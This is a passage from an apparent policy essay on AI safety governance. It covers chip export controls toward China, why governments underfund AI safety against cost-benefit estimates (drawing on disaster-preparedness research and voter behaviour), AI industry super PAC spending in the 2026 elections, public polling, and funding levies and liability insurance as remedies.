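Supporters can make a reasonable safety case for chip controls. If fewer developers have enormous computing power, there are fewer places where a catastrophe could start, and officials can watch those developers more closely. A longer lead also gives American companies time to be careful without being overtaken. A military advantage over China also counts under the domestic benefit test, so the controls needn't be purely about safety to pass.

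Critics reply that the United States isn't using the time to be careful. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the controls as the defensive half of a policy that also aimed to help American companies reach human-level AI first. The January rule partly supports this view. Its conditions protect American supplies of chips and restrict who may use the exported ones, but the Bureau's summary includes no requirement that a Chinese buyer test its models for danger. In the first table's terms, the United States has taken the +5 in advantage without using it to offset the disadvantage of a domestic limit.

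The controls may also make cooperation harder. Chip restrictions dominated negotiations between the two governments for much of the year before AI safety talks revived, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. A Chinese company short of computing power might also cut its safety research first. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but it would reduce the safety benefit to Americans.

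Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of advanced AI, and that the United States should regulate it better at home and can do so without stifling competition. If they are right about competition, domestic rules would be more worthwhile than the first table suggests. Testing requirements might well do that little harm, but a cap on computing strict enough to slow American companies would do more.

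The United States could get more safety from the same chips by attaching different conditions to their sale. It already requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before they leave the country. It could also require the buyer to let independent experts test the models it trains on them, much as the uranium agreement required Russia to dilute weapons material. China might refuse, and inspectors would struggle to tell which models the buyer had trained on which chips. The offer will also become less attractive over the next few years as Huawei's chips improve.

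## Why governments spend less than their own tests would justify

Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply that Americans would gain from a $10 billion AI safety programme. The main federal body for testing AI models gets about $11 million a year. Over a decade that comes to $110 million, roughly 1 percent of the programme's cost. Either the estimate is wrong or American politicians have little to gain from acting on it.

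### Is the test wrong?

A sceptic can defend the small budget by arguing that a government should spend little on AI safety if it doubts the benefit. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of this spending removes, and the $10 billion programme fails the test on Jones's baseline.

Doubt cannot be the whole explanation, because governments also underspend on prevention that they know works. Floods and storms happen every year, so researchers can measure what protection achieves. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) estimated that each dollar the US government spent on preparing for natural disasters prevented about $15 of damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

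The $15 estimate comes from comparing the damage in each American county with the preparedness money it had received over the previous two presidential terms, adjusting for lasting differences between counties, nationwide changes and earlier damage. When preparedness spending rose by 1 percent, damage fell by about 0.105 percent. A 1 percent rise cost $6.7 million and saved $49.4 million in one term, or $7.37 per dollar. The protection wears out slowly, so savings in later terms bring the total to about $15 per dollar.

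The figures are consistent with anything from about $3 to $27 per dollar. The $15 is also an average, so the next project may achieve less than past ones did, but even $3 would justify spending more.

Governments neglect prevention even when they have good evidence for it, so a small budget is weak evidence that AI safety spending doesn't work. A sceptic could better argue that disaster preparedness returns more per dollar. The AI programme returns about $8 per dollar on Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate and $1.60 on their minimum. Preparedness would return about $11 even if Healy and Malhotra had used a discount rate of 7 percent, as Shulman and Thornley do. A ministry might therefore do better to spend its next dollar on flood defences, but that doesn't justify funding neither.

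### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra also tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties that had received more federal disaster money in the previous three years. In the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

On average, every $27,000 spent on disaster relief won one vote. The same sum spent on preparedness would have won no votes but prevented around $400,000 of damage, or $15 for each dollar spent.

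Healy and Malhotra found little support for the obvious explanation, that voters are short-sighted. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, and relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Direct payments to individuals, such as farmers with ruined crops, won votes, but shared relief, such as clearing debris, did not. AI safety research doesn't pay voters directly, so they might not reward it even if the results arrived before the next election.

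Short terms of office can still discourage politicians from funding AI safety. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit takes ten years to arrive, but an American president can be elected to only eight years in office.

Later research found more support for disaster prevention among voters than earlier work did. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) used two large national surveys of Americans to measure what people wanted, which election results can't show directly. Most respondents supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. They also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. In real ballots, measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other measures.

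These findings are compatible with the election results if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Researchers can tell survey respondents what a candidate spent on flood defences, but news coverage tends to start after a flood. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, so they couldn't test this explanation.

Politicians may misjudge the voters too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research showing that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. A legislator who believes this has no reason to publicise prevention, so voters don't hear about it and can't prove the legislator wrong. The same could happen with AI safety, especially since the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

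### Benefits that nobody can observe

Voters can learn from publicity that a programme exists, but not whether it worked. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance each year of a $1 billion AI incident, and a testing centre lowers this to 7.3 percent. The expected saving is just enough to justify the $27 million requested for the American centre. The table shows what would happen in 100 four-year terms.

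| Outcome | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| No incident, and there would have been none anyway | 66 |
| No incident, thanks to the centre | 8 |
| At least one incident despite the centre | 26 |

Voters can't distinguish the 8 terms in which the centre succeeds from the 66 in which the money makes no difference, and in the other 26 the centre appears to have failed. Even though the centre is worth its cost, a minister who creates it therefore risks blame and gets little credit, while few people would notice if the minister didn't create it.

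The problem is worse for rare catastrophes, because an official may go a whole career without seeing one. That makes it safer for the official to doubt a low-probability estimate, whether or not the estimate is right.

### Companies that lobby

Some safety measures cost a few companies a lot and benefit each citizen only a little. Suppose a testing rule costs six AI companies $100 million each and is worth $3 to each of 330 million Americans. The rule passes the domestic benefit test because its benefits total $990 million and its costs $600 million. But any one of the companies would gain by spending $50 million to defeat it, which makes them what Olson calls a privileged group. The public is not a privileged group, since hardly anyone would attend a hearing to defend a $3 benefit.

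The AI industry spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

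According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Their main target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

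The industry then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest effort in such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to AI data centres helped decide key races.

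The money may still have had influence despite these defeats. A state legislator who watched the campaign against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar law. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. That fear should fade if candidates backed by the super PACs keep losing close races. Companies also lobby officials directly, and election results don't measure how well that works.

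Lobbying explains weak regulation better than it explains small research budgets. Grants and government tests cost AI companies little, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money.

### What Americans want

Public opinion favours more caution. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey from September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

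Other polls from the same autumn had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults held that view, including a majority of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations.

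This support may not decide many votes. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, but AI mattered less to them than inflation and the economy. In the survey Labow reported, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Voters who want safer AI but trust neither party have no obvious way to use their vote to reward a politician for it.

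Most of these questions were about rules and the pace of development. Someone who wants stricter standards for companies might still oppose higher taxes for safety research. The closest evidence on public institutions is a July poll, described in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), in which both parties' voters supported a federal AI agency and government-designed tests.

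### Do cost-benefit arguments persuade politicians?

When Shulman and Thornley published a draft of their paper, a sympathetic commenter doubted that cost-benefit analysis would persuade elected politicians. The commenter argued that civil servants have to apply such tests to routine decisions, but that many voters and politicians find them boring or even repellent. Appeals to future generations might inspire more people and so make larger budgets politically possible.

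They replied that they were proposing a rule for how much to spend, not the only argument for spending it. Under their rule, governments should fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, plus anything else citizens would willingly pay for to help other people, including future generations. They said advocates should use moral arguments if these help to get those measures funded. The commenter accepted that this left little disagreement between them.

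Analysts usually dislike basing a large budget on a speculative estimate. One counterargument is that such an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, provided it is unbiased. But a finance ministry can't easily tell whether an estimate is unbiased, especially when it comes from people who want the money.

The ozone and smallpox precedents give both sides some support. A cost-benefit study seems to have helped on ozone, but the prospect of large savings from eradicating smallpox achieved little until President Johnson wanted a new initiative. These are only two cases, but they suggest that such studies help most when officials already have a decision to make. Politicians have hardly had a chance to respond to such a study on AI safety, because the British and American budget documents contain no estimate of domestic benefits.

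### What has closed the gap elsewhere

A visible disaster can increase spending quickly, though often on the wrong thing. After September 11, 2001, federal preparedness spending roughly doubled, from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 one. But Healy and Malhotra show that the increase came from firefighter grants, which were mostly related to terrorism. Excluding those grants, spending per person fell from $1.59 to $0.53. A major AI-assisted cyberattack might similarly increase funding for network security and reduce it for research on loss of control.

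A disaster may also increase spending on relief instead of prevention. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that after a California earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, critics focused on the government's failure to help victims.

Legislators can require officials to study a risk before it causes a disaster. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which told the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technologies. But requiring an assessment doesn't oblige anyone to spend money on reducing the risk. Officials can also weaken an analysis by changing what it counts, as they did with the social cost of carbon. It might be more useful to require officials to publish a break-even figure with each budget request and later report any losses the programme prevented.

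An earmarked fund protects money from the yearly competition for votes, but it doesn't guarantee the result. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards disposing of their waste. The fee raised tens of billions of dollars, but the government never opened the planned repository and stopped collecting the fee in 2014. For AI, a levy of 0.1 percent on Nvidia's current revenue would raise about $460 million a year, 17 times the requested budget of the American centre, though Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

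Liability can make prevention worthwhile for companies, which leaves less for governments to fund. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save the country an average of $250 million a year but save the company only $25 million, so the company wouldn't pay for it.

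If the law required insurance for the full damage, a fair premium would be $500 million a year, and the precaution would cut it to $250 million, so the company would now choose the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check what the company does. Otherwise insurance may make the company less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout notes that some insurers have also charged too little for risk to win customers.

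He proposes a narrow legal requirement for the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. A company couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Even a joint insurer might be unable to pay for $500 billion of damage, and no payment could compensate for the deaths of most of humanity. Insurance is therefore better suited to severe accidents than to the global catastrophes that dominate Shulman and Thornley's estimate. Congress would also have to impose the requirement on companies that have shown they will spend millions to defeat a legislator.
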